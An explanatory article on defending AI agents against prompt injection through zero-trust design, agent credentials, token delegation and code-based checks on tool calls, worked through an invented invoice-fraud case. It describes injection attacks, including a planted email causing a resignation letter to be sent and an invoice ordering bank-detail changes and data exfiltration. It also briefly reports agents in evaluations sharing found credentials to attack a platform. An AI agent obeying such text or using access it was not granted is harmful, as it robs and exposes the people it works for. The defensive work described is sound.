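# Zero-trust design for AI agents and the sharing of threat intelligence on prompt injection

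## Prompt injection, zero trust and threat intelligence: the background

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read files, query databases, send email or move money. Prompt injection is text that makes such a model follow an attacker's instructions. Agents read and act on a lot of text that outsiders can write, so a successful injection can lead to a payment or a leaked file. Two older ideas from computer security are relevant to this problem. Zero trust is a security design that checks every request against policy and never trusts one just because of where it comes from. Threat intelligence is what organisations learn about attacks and share so that others can look for them.

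### The agent loop and its missing boundary

An agent works in a loop. Software around the model assembles an input from the operating company's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, the software runs the function and adds the result to the input. The model then reads the longer input and responds again, until it gives a final answer or the software stops it. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that a malicious document can corrupt this memory during a routine web search and influence an unrelated session weeks later.

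The model can act on the bank or the mailbox only by writing a request for ordinary software to carry out, so the request can be checked first.

A language model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email as one sequence of text. Developers mark off the segments and train the model to give the company and the user more weight than a document. This helps a good deal, but it is a learned tendency, and unfamiliar wording can defeat it. By contrast, a program can send a database the command and the data through separate channels, and the database will not run the data as a command. According to SuperAlign, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that current model architectures cannot reliably separate commands from data. Part of the difficulty is that legitimate documents also contain instructions. A real invoice may say "pay within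 30 days" or "quote this reference", and an agent that ignored all such instructions would be useless.

In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model, while in an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in content that the agent will read while working for someone else. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls the indirect kind agent hijacking. Almost any content can be used, and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and forum posts among its examples. It also describes an attack that OpenAI's own automated attacker found against the company's browser agent. A planted email told the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while doing that task and sent the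 resignation letter.

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The attacker in the resignation case had no access to the user's outgoing mail and relied on the agent's access instead. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six agencies from five countries wrote together, gives an example from procurement. A company gives an agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts so that it can handle approvals and vendor messages. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. Every action runs under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the company is slow to notice.

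### How often injection succeeds

The best models now resist most prompt injection attempts. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of independent safety tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on injection. Attackers compromised them within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Some models with downloadable weights did far worse. Attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company's exposure therefore depends greatly on which model it chooses. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws its attacks from public competitions with prize money, and the company keeps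 the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for the earlier Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% within 15 attempts, hardly better than its predecessor's. Gray Swan's tracker now refers to version 2.0 of its injection benchmark, so the July and December numbers may not be comparable.

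Indirect attacks remain harder to stop than direct ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for the model, which show 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect. At those rates, about one in 10,000 direct attempts succeeds, compared with about one in 35 indirect attempts.

An attack success rate that sounds negligible for one agent can still matter across many agents. If an attacker sends one poisoned invoice to each of 1,000 companies, and each company's agent follows the injected instructions 0.2% of the time, the attacker can expect about two successes. Real campaigns may succeed more or less often than benchmark attacks.

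The success rate of attacks also depends on the setting. VentureBeat noted that an adaptive attacker got through Opus 4.8's defenses on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with added safeguards, and that the model was much weaker in a browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. This is a large improvement, but zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of around 2% on similar scenarios, and the result does not measure resistance to kinds of attack that the testers did not try.

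Tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported in July that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, and OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses that people were not finding at scale. Human attackers with an incentive have nonetheless done well. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, described a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models. They had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, and every model was vulnerable. Adaptive attackers, who rewrite their text after each failure, have beaten published defences. In tests covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), even a newly trained defence that stopped almost all off-the-shelf attacks was somewhat less effective against adaptive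 ones.

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Successful attacks on the strongest models have since become much rarer, but there is still no guarantee against them, so a company whose agent can move money needs a plan for an attack that succeeds.

### Zero trust, and what changes when the requester is a model

Zero trust was designed for a similar situation, in which the intruder is already inside. Companies used to put a strong barrier around the internal network and give authenticated users broad access behind it. An attacker who got past the barrier could move from machine to machine with little to stop them. The standard reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published as NIST Special Publication 800-207. It compares such a trusted area to the departure side of an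 airport, where everyone counts as safe because everyone has passed the same checkpoint. Zero trust instead assumes that an attacker is present and requires an accurate decision on each request, granting only the privileges the task needs.

The publication sets out seven tenets, here in shortened form:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, and a place on the internal network confers no trust.
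3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs.
4. A dynamic policy decides on access. It can weigh the requester's identity, the state of the device, past behaviour and circumstances such as the time or a reported attack.
5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of everything it owns or connects.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the organisation keeps re-evaluating them while access lasts.
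7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its systems and traffic, and uses it to improve policy.

Two components put the tenets into practice. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point, which sits in the request's path, carries out that decision. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which evaluates the request and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which issues any session credential and tells the enforcement point to open or close the connection. No further policy applies past the enforcement point, so designers try to place it as close to the resource as they can to keep the area of unchecked trust behind it small.

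This scheme already counts software as a possible requester, so it can include agents without new terms. It deals less well with an authorised agent that has been hijacked and is following an attacker's instructions. The agent's identity and credentials are genuine, its host has the latest patches, and it has permission to schedule payments, but none of these attributes reveal that an outsider chose the action.

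Zero-trust design for agents therefore also treats the model's output as an untrusted request, as a careful web application treats user input. The enforcement point now sits between the model and its tools, where it checks each tool call before the surrounding software runs it. It must consider who is asking, the call's arguments (such as the account or recipient), where the data behind those arguments came from, and what the agent has done so far.

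The third tenet also needs tightening. A session is too long a unit for an agent, since a single document can compromise it midway through. The Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance warns that if a system evaluates permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale approval later. Checking every call separately is still not enough, because, as Chu observes, actions that are each authorised can cause harm in combination. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer list and to send emails, but emailing the list may be a data breach.

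### Threat intelligence

All of this protects one organisation at a time, while an attacker can send the same text to thousands. Organisations usually address that imbalance by sharing threat intelligence. An indicator is an observable sign of an attack that another organisation can search for, such as an internet address, a domain name or a code computed from a malicious file. A technique is the method behind the attack. A description of a technique tends to stay useful for longer than an indicator, because an attacker can replace an address in minutes but has to work to find a new method. A feed is a regularly updated stream of indicators or detection rules sent to subscribers. Sharing centres, often one to an industry, gather reports from members and circulate warnings. Rose and colleagues list threat intelligence services among the inputs to the policy engine in a zero-trust system, so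 a warning from one company can change what another company's system allows. Prompt injection, which attackers already attempt on the open web, does not fit these terms well, because the telling sign may be a passage of text that the attacker can easily reword, and it may sit inside a document that the victim cannot show to anyone.

### The invoice case

The following invented example illustrates the mechanisms described below. A mid-sized manufacturer uses an accounts-payable agent to read supplier invoices, look up bank details and schedule payments. This goes against the advice of the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The manufacturer has issued the agent its own credentials and initially given it five tools.

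| Tool | Ordinary use | What the permission allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | Open incoming invoices | All messages and attachments in the accounts mailbox, to which anyone can write |
| Look up supplier | Find bank details and open orders | All 400 supplier records, with contacts and account numbers |
| Update supplier | Correct an address or a contact name | Changes to any field, including the account number |
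| Schedule payment | Queue an approved invoice | Payments of up to €20,000 without human sign-off |
| Send email | Acknowledge an invoice or query an amount | Messages and attachments to any address |

Normally, the agent opens an invoice, matches it to an order, looks up the supplier's account, schedules the payment and sends an acknowledgement. Then an invoice arrives in the name of an existing supplier, for a real order, but it contains instructions for the agent to change the supplier's account number and send the full supplier list to an outside address.

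If the injection works, the agent updates the record, retrieves the list, emails it and schedules the payment as usual, but to the attacker's account. Each call is within the agent's permissions. The log shows what looks like routine accounts work, and the manufacturer may not learn of the theft until the real supplier asks why it has not been paid.

One of the two demands is easier to refuse. Paying an invoice never requires sending 400 suppliers' details to a stranger, so the manufacturer could forbid that outright and lose nothing. But suppliers do change banks, and some announce it on an invoice, so the manufacturer can't as easily forbid changes to bank details.

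## Agent identity and delegated authority

The hijacked invoice agent can do whatever its credentials allow. A credential is anything a program presents to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a password, a key or a token. Companies in a hurry often give an agent an employee's login, or a service account (an account for software rather than people) that an older program already uses. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a case with no attacker, in which a procurement agent runs on an existing service account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders beyond its authority and changed suppliers' bank details during a routine data "fix", which the finance system approved automatically.

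### From registration to revocation

The alternative starts with registering the agent under an identity separate from every employee and every other program. Its registry entry names an owner, a purpose, and the tools and data the agent may use. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise companies to keep such a registry, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and block any agent or key that is missing from it. Many companies would struggle to do this. Valenzuela's *The Agent Identity Problem* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only 21% of organisations had a real-time inventory of their agents.

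The company also needs to verify that a program asking for access is the registered agent. A stored password is weak proof because anyone who copies it can pose as the agent. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving identities to running programs, or workloads, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE puts a small helper program on each machine, and the helper first proves to a central server which machine it is on. When the invoice agent starts up, it can then request an identity without presenting a secret. The helper gets details about the requesting process from the operating system, such as its user account and the software package it came from. If these match a registration entry, the agent receives a signed certificate with its name on it. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and the helper renews it automatically.

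The six agencies recommend that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. Such proof is good evidence about the program, but not about its input. The hijacked invoice agent would pass this test, because the injection changes the model's input without changing the code.

Once it has an identity, the agent can request an access token from an authorisation server, usually through the OAuth standard. A typical token is a signed record of who issued it, which service should accept it, which operations it permits and when it expires. Many companies instead use an API key, a fixed string that often gives access to everything a service offers until someone replaces it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Anyone who finds an API key can use it, and anyone who finds an ordinary token can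 use it until it expires. The post recommends an OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a cryptographic key that the holder must use with each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program ask for permission to read one supplier's record, whereas older tokens might cover all suppliers.

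Agents can also find credentials that someone has left exposed. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes an incident in which OpenAI agents, during cybersecurity evaluations, discovered working credentials for the AI platform Hugging Face and shared them with one another. The evaluator METR found that around 700 agents took part in the resulting attack. The agents could not have used expired credentials, but they also exploited software vulnerabilities and might have got in anyway.

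The last stage is revocation, when the company withdraws a credential because the agent has retired or something has gone wrong. Revocation often doesn't take effect immediately, because many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, and so accept a revoked token until it expires. If the manufacturer revokes a ten-minute token after one minute, the hijacked agent may be able to use it for another nine, and software can do a lot in that time. A service can close the gap by checking every token with the issuer, which delays each request, or the issuer can notify services when it revokes a token. The company must also disable the agent's registration, or the agent will obtain another token.

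### Acting on someone's behalf

An agent usually works on someone's behalf, and its token should identify that person. OAuth's token exchange standard, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, supports this. The agent sends the authorisation server two tokens, one representing the user who asked for the work and one representing itself. The server checks both against the company's policy and returns a new token whose subject field identifies the user and whose actor field identifies the agent. A service that receives this token can then require that both the user and the agent have permission for the request. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the user, so the service cannot tell that an agent was involved.

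A scenario in the Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance shows why the user's identity matters. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider from outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. If the agent's request to the log server had also carried the insider's identity, the server could have refused it.

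Token exchange would not stop the poisoned invoice in the same way. The attacker never logs in, so the token would identify an accounts clerk and the invoice agent, not the attacker. Both have permission to update supplier records.

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as the protocol's main method of authorising agents. When an agent's software contacts a protected MCP server (the program that offers a tool), the server directs it to an authorisation server, where the user logs in and approves the access. The software then receives a token for that one MCP server. Under the 2025 versions of the protocol, an MCP server must reject tokens meant for other services and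 must not pass the agent's token on to another system behind it. Otherwise a token for a calendar tool might also give access to the payment system. But those versions make authorisation optional, and a tool on the agent's own machine normally takes its credentials from local settings. A company's use of MCP is therefore weak evidence of how tightly it has restricted its agents.

An agent may also hand part of its work to a sub-agent, and the authority it delegates should shrink each time this happens. For example, the invoice agent may be able to read and update one supplier's record, but a sub-agent it asks to check the postal address only needs to read that address. The invoice agent can exchange its token for a narrower one that expires no later than its own, and any authority the sub-agent delegates can only be narrower still.

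RFC 8693 only partly supports this. A token can list the earlier actors in the chain, so an investigator can see that the sub-agent was working for the invoice agent, which was working for the clerk. However, the earlier actors are listed for information only, and services must base their decisions on the user and the current actor. The standard also doesn't require permissions to narrow along the chain, so the authorisation server's policy has to enforce that. NIST points to a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to carry the limits of a request along the whole chain of calls.

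*What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the access-control vendor Permit.io, describes agent A calling agent B, which calls service C. Service C often receives only B's credential, so it has no information about the limits the original user set. The six agencies want every delegation to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants, and they want agents barred from changing their own privileges.

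### The invoice under two kinds of credential

The manufacturer could have run its agent under the service account that its reporting and month-end programs already use. Alternatively, ordinary software could read the order number on each invoice, find the supplier in the order system and request a ten-minute token for that supplier's record. The model must not be able to choose which supplier the token covers, because a hijacked agent could then request tokens for 400 suppliers.

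| Within the hijacked agent's reach | Shared service account | Ten-minute token for one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier details it can read | All 400 records | One record |
| Account numbers it can change | All 400 | One |
| Other systems | The general ledger and anything else the older programs use | None through this token |
| Time available | Until someone changes the password, perhaps months | Ten minutes |
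| Identity in the database log | The shared account | The agent and the clerk it acts for |

The token limits the attacker to one supplier's details from the database instead of 400, but the attacker can still redirect that supplier's payments. The invoice names the supplier the attacker wants to impersonate, so the token covers the record the attacker wants to change.

The token also does not restrict the agent's other tools. The agent could still read other suppliers' bank details in old invoices in the mailbox, and it could still make several payments of €20,000 to the altered account. Each tool therefore needs its own narrow token. The mailbox token could allow the agent to open only one message, and the payment token could allow only one payment, no larger than the order.

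Token expiry also has limits. The false account number stays in the supplier's record after the token expires, and later payments will go to that account until somebody notices. If the agent carries the poisoned text over to its next invoice, it will receive a fresh token for the next supplier, and the attacker can alter suppliers' records one by one. The manufacturer can prevent this carryover by starting each invoice in a new session with no memory of the last.

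### What governments advise, and what NIST is building

The six agencies, which include the Australian Cyber Security Centre and come from the Five Eyes alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, would probably object to the invoice agent even with its narrow tokens. In their procurement scenario, the agent had broad access, and other agents had also come to trust its output without checking it. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and to present fresh proof of identity before every privileged call. They want the company to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed, and routine credentials to expire when the job is done.

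Even with these measures, the agencies would limit agents to low-risk tasks and require human approval before high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions are high-impact. Under this advice, the invoice agent could match invoices to orders and prepare payments, but a person would release the money. These limits rule out much of the work companies want agents for. The agencies say they are cautious because current standards and testing methods are immature, so they may relax the advice as those improve.

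NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. If the invoice agent asked a clerk to approve every new token, the clerk would probably soon stop reading the requests.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed doing this for agent identity and asked for comments by 2 April. They asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, how a company can grant least privilege when it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do, and how it can tie an agent's action to the person who approved it. They also asked which controls limit the damage after a successful prompt injection.

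Its candidate standards included MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE and OpenID Connect, which adds login information to OAuth. They also included the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) and Next Generation Access Control. SCIM automates the creation and removal of accounts across many systems, which would help a company retire an agent everywhere at once. Next Generation Access Control represents users, resources and policies as a graph and can change permissions in response to events.

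The paper excluded, at least at first, agents from untrusted outside sources and systems that only retrieve documents to answer questions. The manufacturer's invoice agent would be in scope, but a supplier's agent for sending invoices would not. Attribit ID's *The NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* criticises the proposal for omitting revocation from its main focus areas. The criticism is only partly fair, since the proposal includes a question about how to revoke agents' keys and lists SCIM as a way to revoke their identities.

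The project has since produced principles but no working example. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the paper received more than 600 responses. The August post used them to describe common bad practices, such as employees sharing their passwords with agents. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten design principles. In Biometric Update's summary, each agent should be an accountable identity that the company can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, so that an injected instruction cannot widen its permissions.

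NIST acknowledges that existing standards and products do not yet satisfy all ten. In November, NCCoE was still inviting comments through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The project will produce a practice guide based on laboratory builds.

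### A valid identity with an attacker's instructions

The main objection to all this work is that an authorised agent still passes every identity check after it is hijacked. Valenzuela, writing for the security training organisation SANS, describes an agent that reads a vendor's contract, follows hidden instructions to send out the credentials it holds, and gives the user an ordinary summary, while the logs show nothing unusual. A commenter on NIST's August post similarly argued that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

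This is right about detection, since better certificates will not reveal that an invoice contains hostile text. But in the same article, Valenzuela counts eight of the ten threats on a leading industry list for agents as basically failures of identity and authorisation, and treats an inventory of agents as a precondition for every other control. Identity checks can also limit the damage from an undetected attack, as in the example where an attack could affect one supplier record instead of 400.

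They also help the manufacturer find out what happened. SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* describes an agent that processes expense reports with a fixed key. The logs show that the agent's account called the expenses system, but not whose expenses it was handling or which function it used. With a separate token for each invoice, the manufacturer could list every call the agent made after opening the poisoned one. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, adds that identity and token logs are useful evidence because the agent does not write them. The logs would not identify the attacker, though.

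Separate credentials also make it easier to stop the agent. If it shares an account with the month-end programs, shutting the account down also stops the company from closing its books, and staff may hesitate while the attack continues. If the agent has its own identity, staff can cut it off without stopping the other programs. But someone must first notice a problem in the agent's behaviour or receive a warning from another company. If the attacker needs only one call, to change one account number that the agent has permission to change, revocation will come too late. To prevent that, the manufacturer has to check the call before it runs.

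## Checking every tool call against a policy

When the hijacked invoice agent tries to pay the attacker, the model writes a tool call with the supplier, the account number and an amount, such as €8,400. The enforcement point holds the call and passes it to the decision point, along with the agent's identity and the invoice it is working on. The decision point looks up facts in the manufacturer's own records, such as the supplier's account number and the unpaid amount on the order, and compares the call with the policy. It can allow the call, refuse it or hold it for a person to decide. If it allows the call, the enforcement point sends exactly those arguments to the payment system. If it refuses, the model receives an error message with the reason, so the agent can finish the rest of its work.

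### Why the check is ordinary code that refuses by default

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that the decision point must be ordinary code. Code can check whether a payment exceeds a limit, however an attacker words the malicious instruction. A second language model, asked whether the call looks dangerous, could be misled by the same text as the first. The call must also have separate fields, because only another model could interpret a request like "please settle the Acme invoice".

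Some companies use a model as the checker, with fair results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read, so text injected into a document can't reach the checker directly. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, usually because it identified the danger but interpreted the user's words as giving more permission than they did. That is much better than no check, but a rule that compares two account numbers doesn't make this kind of mistake. Code is also faster. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured about three microseconds per decision for their rule checker, while a model-based checker they rebuilt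 for comparison made runs 74% longer.

Nobody can list every harmful call in advance, so a gap in the policy should cause a failed task rather than a theft. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a system that blocks any call that matches no rule. The wording of a rule matters too. Yu and colleagues point out that "refuse if the recipient is unknown" can let a call through when the software is missing the relevant fact, whereas "allow only if the recipient is known" stops it.

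Each tool call also needs a fresh decision, because the facts may have changed. An account number that was genuine when the agent started in the morning may be out of date by noon, or another clerk may have already paid the order. Human approval has to be fresh too. In NOMOS, each attempt to change something uses up the user's confirmation, so a retry needs a new one. Even a list of trusted destinations can go out of date. O'Reilly recounts how researchers at the security company Noma showed in 2025 that text planted in a web form could make a Salesforce agent send customer data to an outside domain. The domain was on Salesforce's trusted list, but its registration had lapsed, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars.

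### A policy for the invoice agent

In the policy below, "the supplier" means the one in the manufacturer's order system, even if the invoice or the model's output names a different one. The decision point rejects any call that fails a "require" line, or for which it can't find the facts needed to check one.

```
DEFAULT: refuse

read_inbox(message)
    require message is the invoice for this session
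    allow

look_up_supplier(supplier)
    require supplier is the one on the order
    allow

update_supplier(supplier, field, new_value)
    require supplier is the one on the order
    allow         if field is postal_address or contact_name
    ask a person  if field is account_number or email_address

schedule_payment(supplier, account, amount)
    require supplier is the one on the order
    require account is that supplier's account on file
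    require amount is no more than the unpaid part of the order
    allow         if amount is 20,000 euros or less
    ask a person  if amount is more than 20,000 euros

send_email(recipient, text, attachments)
    require recipient is the supplier's email address on file
    require attachments is empty
    allow
```

Under this policy, the injected request to change the supplier's account number waits for a clerk, who should phone the supplier on a number already on file, not one printed on the invoice. If the agent tries to pay the new account in the meantime, the decision point blocks the payment because the account is not yet on file. The request to send out the supplier list fails because the agent can look up only one supplier and can't email even that record to the attacker's address.

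A slightly looser payment rule, such as "require account is on file for a supplier", would fail because it doesn't specify which supplier. An attacker who was also a minor supplier could plant text that sent other suppliers' payments to the attacker's own account, and the rule would allow every such payment. Yu and colleagues saw a similar failure in tests on simulated banking tasks, where their policy allowed payments to anyone the user had named or had paid before. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, injected text caused payments to earlier payees in 11 of 140 tests. One agent sent $40,000 in four instalments when the user had only asked a question. The benchmark counted no successful attacks because none of the money reached the attacker's account.

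### Who writes the rules

The manufacturer's staff can write this policy by hand because the agent does the same job every day. A general assistant gets a new task each time, so Progent has a language model write the policy from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside content. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, and rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it.

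The agent may need more permissions as it works. For example, if the user asks it to carry out a to-do list in an email, the first policy allows only a search for that email, and a later one must add the tools that the list requires. The policy-writing model can propose these changes. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one refuses. A change that allows no new calls takes effect at once. Any other change needs approval, so an injection that manipulates the policy-writing model can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed.

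Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with planted injections. With OpenAI's gpt-4o as both agent and policy writer, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests the software automatically approved every proposed widening of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies properly, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, and only 6% of updates needed approval. Task completion on AgentDojo fell from 79.4% to 76.3%, according to figures that Yu and colleagues cite.

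*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that poisoned tool results may lead the update step to loosen the policy. The solver prevents this only if the approver is willing to refuse some changes. In Shi and colleagues' tests, however, attacks aimed at the update step raised the success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval.

NOMOS starts from a company's written policy instead of the user's request. A model translates the policy into rules five times, using a fixed list of conditions, and the software keeps the rules that a majority of the translations share. It then checks tool calls against those rules without using a model. The translation step made serious mistakes. The model turned a sentence about authenticating the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the tools that perform it.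 Automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer.

Some errors appeared only when the rules were applied. A telecom company's instruction to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rules over old transcripts, where the ban would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. A company that lets a model draft its policy can run the same test before enforcing it.

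Yu and colleagues also ran several defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the open-weight model gemma-4-26B as the agent:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| A model selects the tools before the task starts | 11.8% | 58.3% | 49.7% |
| Progent, with model-written policies | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
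| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

The evaluation used only 16 different user tasks, so the differences in task completion without an attack are uncertain. The attack results are more certain, and the same NOMOS rules also cut attack success from 44.1% to zero with Llama-3.3-70B.

Selecting tools in advance did better in a comparison reported in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026). With gpt-4o, it held attack success to 6.5% without reducing the number of tasks completed. This method would do little to protect the invoice agent, however, because the attacker wants to use the same tools that the job requires.

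Twelve of Progent's 16 remaining failures came from requests to pay a bill. The user hadn't named the account, so a policy written from the request couldn't restrict it. NOMOS stopped these attacks, but it also refused the genuine payment when the account number appeared only in the bill. The manufacturer avoids this problem by taking account numbers from its own records, except when a supplier is new. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a list of known payees also blocked a legitimate first payment and reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80%. The list blocked seven calls directed at the attacker, but both models in that test already had an attack success rate of zero without it. A company with a strong model may therefore have legitimate work refused every week and rarely benefit from the rule.

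### Tool descriptions as untrusted input

An agent that uses the Model Context Protocol asks each server for the names, descriptions and argument formats of its tools. The server's reply goes into the model's input, so a malicious server can put an injection there. Chu gives the example of a server that steals data through instructions hidden in its tool descriptions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) notes that no central authority verifies that descriptions fully match what the tools do.

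Tool descriptions can also mislead a model that writes or applies the policy. Most of Progent's failures on Agent Security Bench involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Yan had a model sort ordinary, honestly described tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, and then simulated a rule that banned one category. The model's errors let through 14% of the tools in that category.

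The usual answer is a registry of tools that the company has reviewed. The enforcement point refuses calls to any other tool, and the agent's software keeps other tools' descriptions out of the model's input. The registry also pins each tool by recording its exact version and a hash, a short code computed from the description and argument format. If the server later sends different text, the hash no longer matches, and the tool stays off until someone reviews it again. The hash can also cover the code of a program on the manufacturer's own machines, but not the code of a tool on someone else's server. That server's operator could change what the tool does without changing its description, so even approved tools still need the limits on arguments.

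### Tasks that nobody can foresee

Fixed rules suit the invoice agent better than a general assistant. An O'Reilly article describes a coding agent that summarises a file, writes and runs code, and queries company data in a single session. The article recommends granting each permission only for the action that needs it, but someone still has to decide which actions are reasonable. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, NOMOS blocked every executed attack, but the agent completed only 14.3% of its ordinary work. Yu and colleagues attribute most such losses to tasks that require the agent to act on names or addresses it finds while reading. A rule that trusts only what the user named will refuse such actions.

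An alternative is to test what caused the call. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pauses the agent after it reads something, removes the instructions from the suspect text and runs the model again without executing anything. If the model no longer proposes the same call, the text probably prompted it. *AgentSentry* then cleans the text, revises the call and lets the agent continue. Across three models on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded and agents completed 76.1% of their tasks under attack. The false alarm rate was between 2% and 5%.

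This test needs no list of permitted actions, but it requires extra model runs, and its observed success rate does not guarantee that it will stop new attacks. It may be the best available choice for a general assistant. An agent that moves money can use it alongside fixed payment limits.

### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

The rule that payments must go to the account on file depends on another rule, which requires approval for changes to account numbers. Without that approval, the agent could put the attacker's account on file, and a payment to it would pass the check. The manufacturer could also hold payments to any recently changed account. The policy also keeps the agent from getting around the €20,000 cap with several smaller payments, because it compares each one with the unpaid part of the order, which shrinks as payments go out.

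Other sequences are harder to detect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must send an auditor only the summary totals of some supplier invoices. An injected note makes it copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so a check on that call alone finds nothing wrong.

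Hossain and colleagues propose a decision point that remembers earlier calls and tracks which data the agent used to make each file. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, this reduced harmful outcomes from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, while ordinary tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. Without the memory of earlier steps, the decision point's detection rate for harmful sequences fell from 86% to 20%. Incomplete records lowered the rate to 64%.

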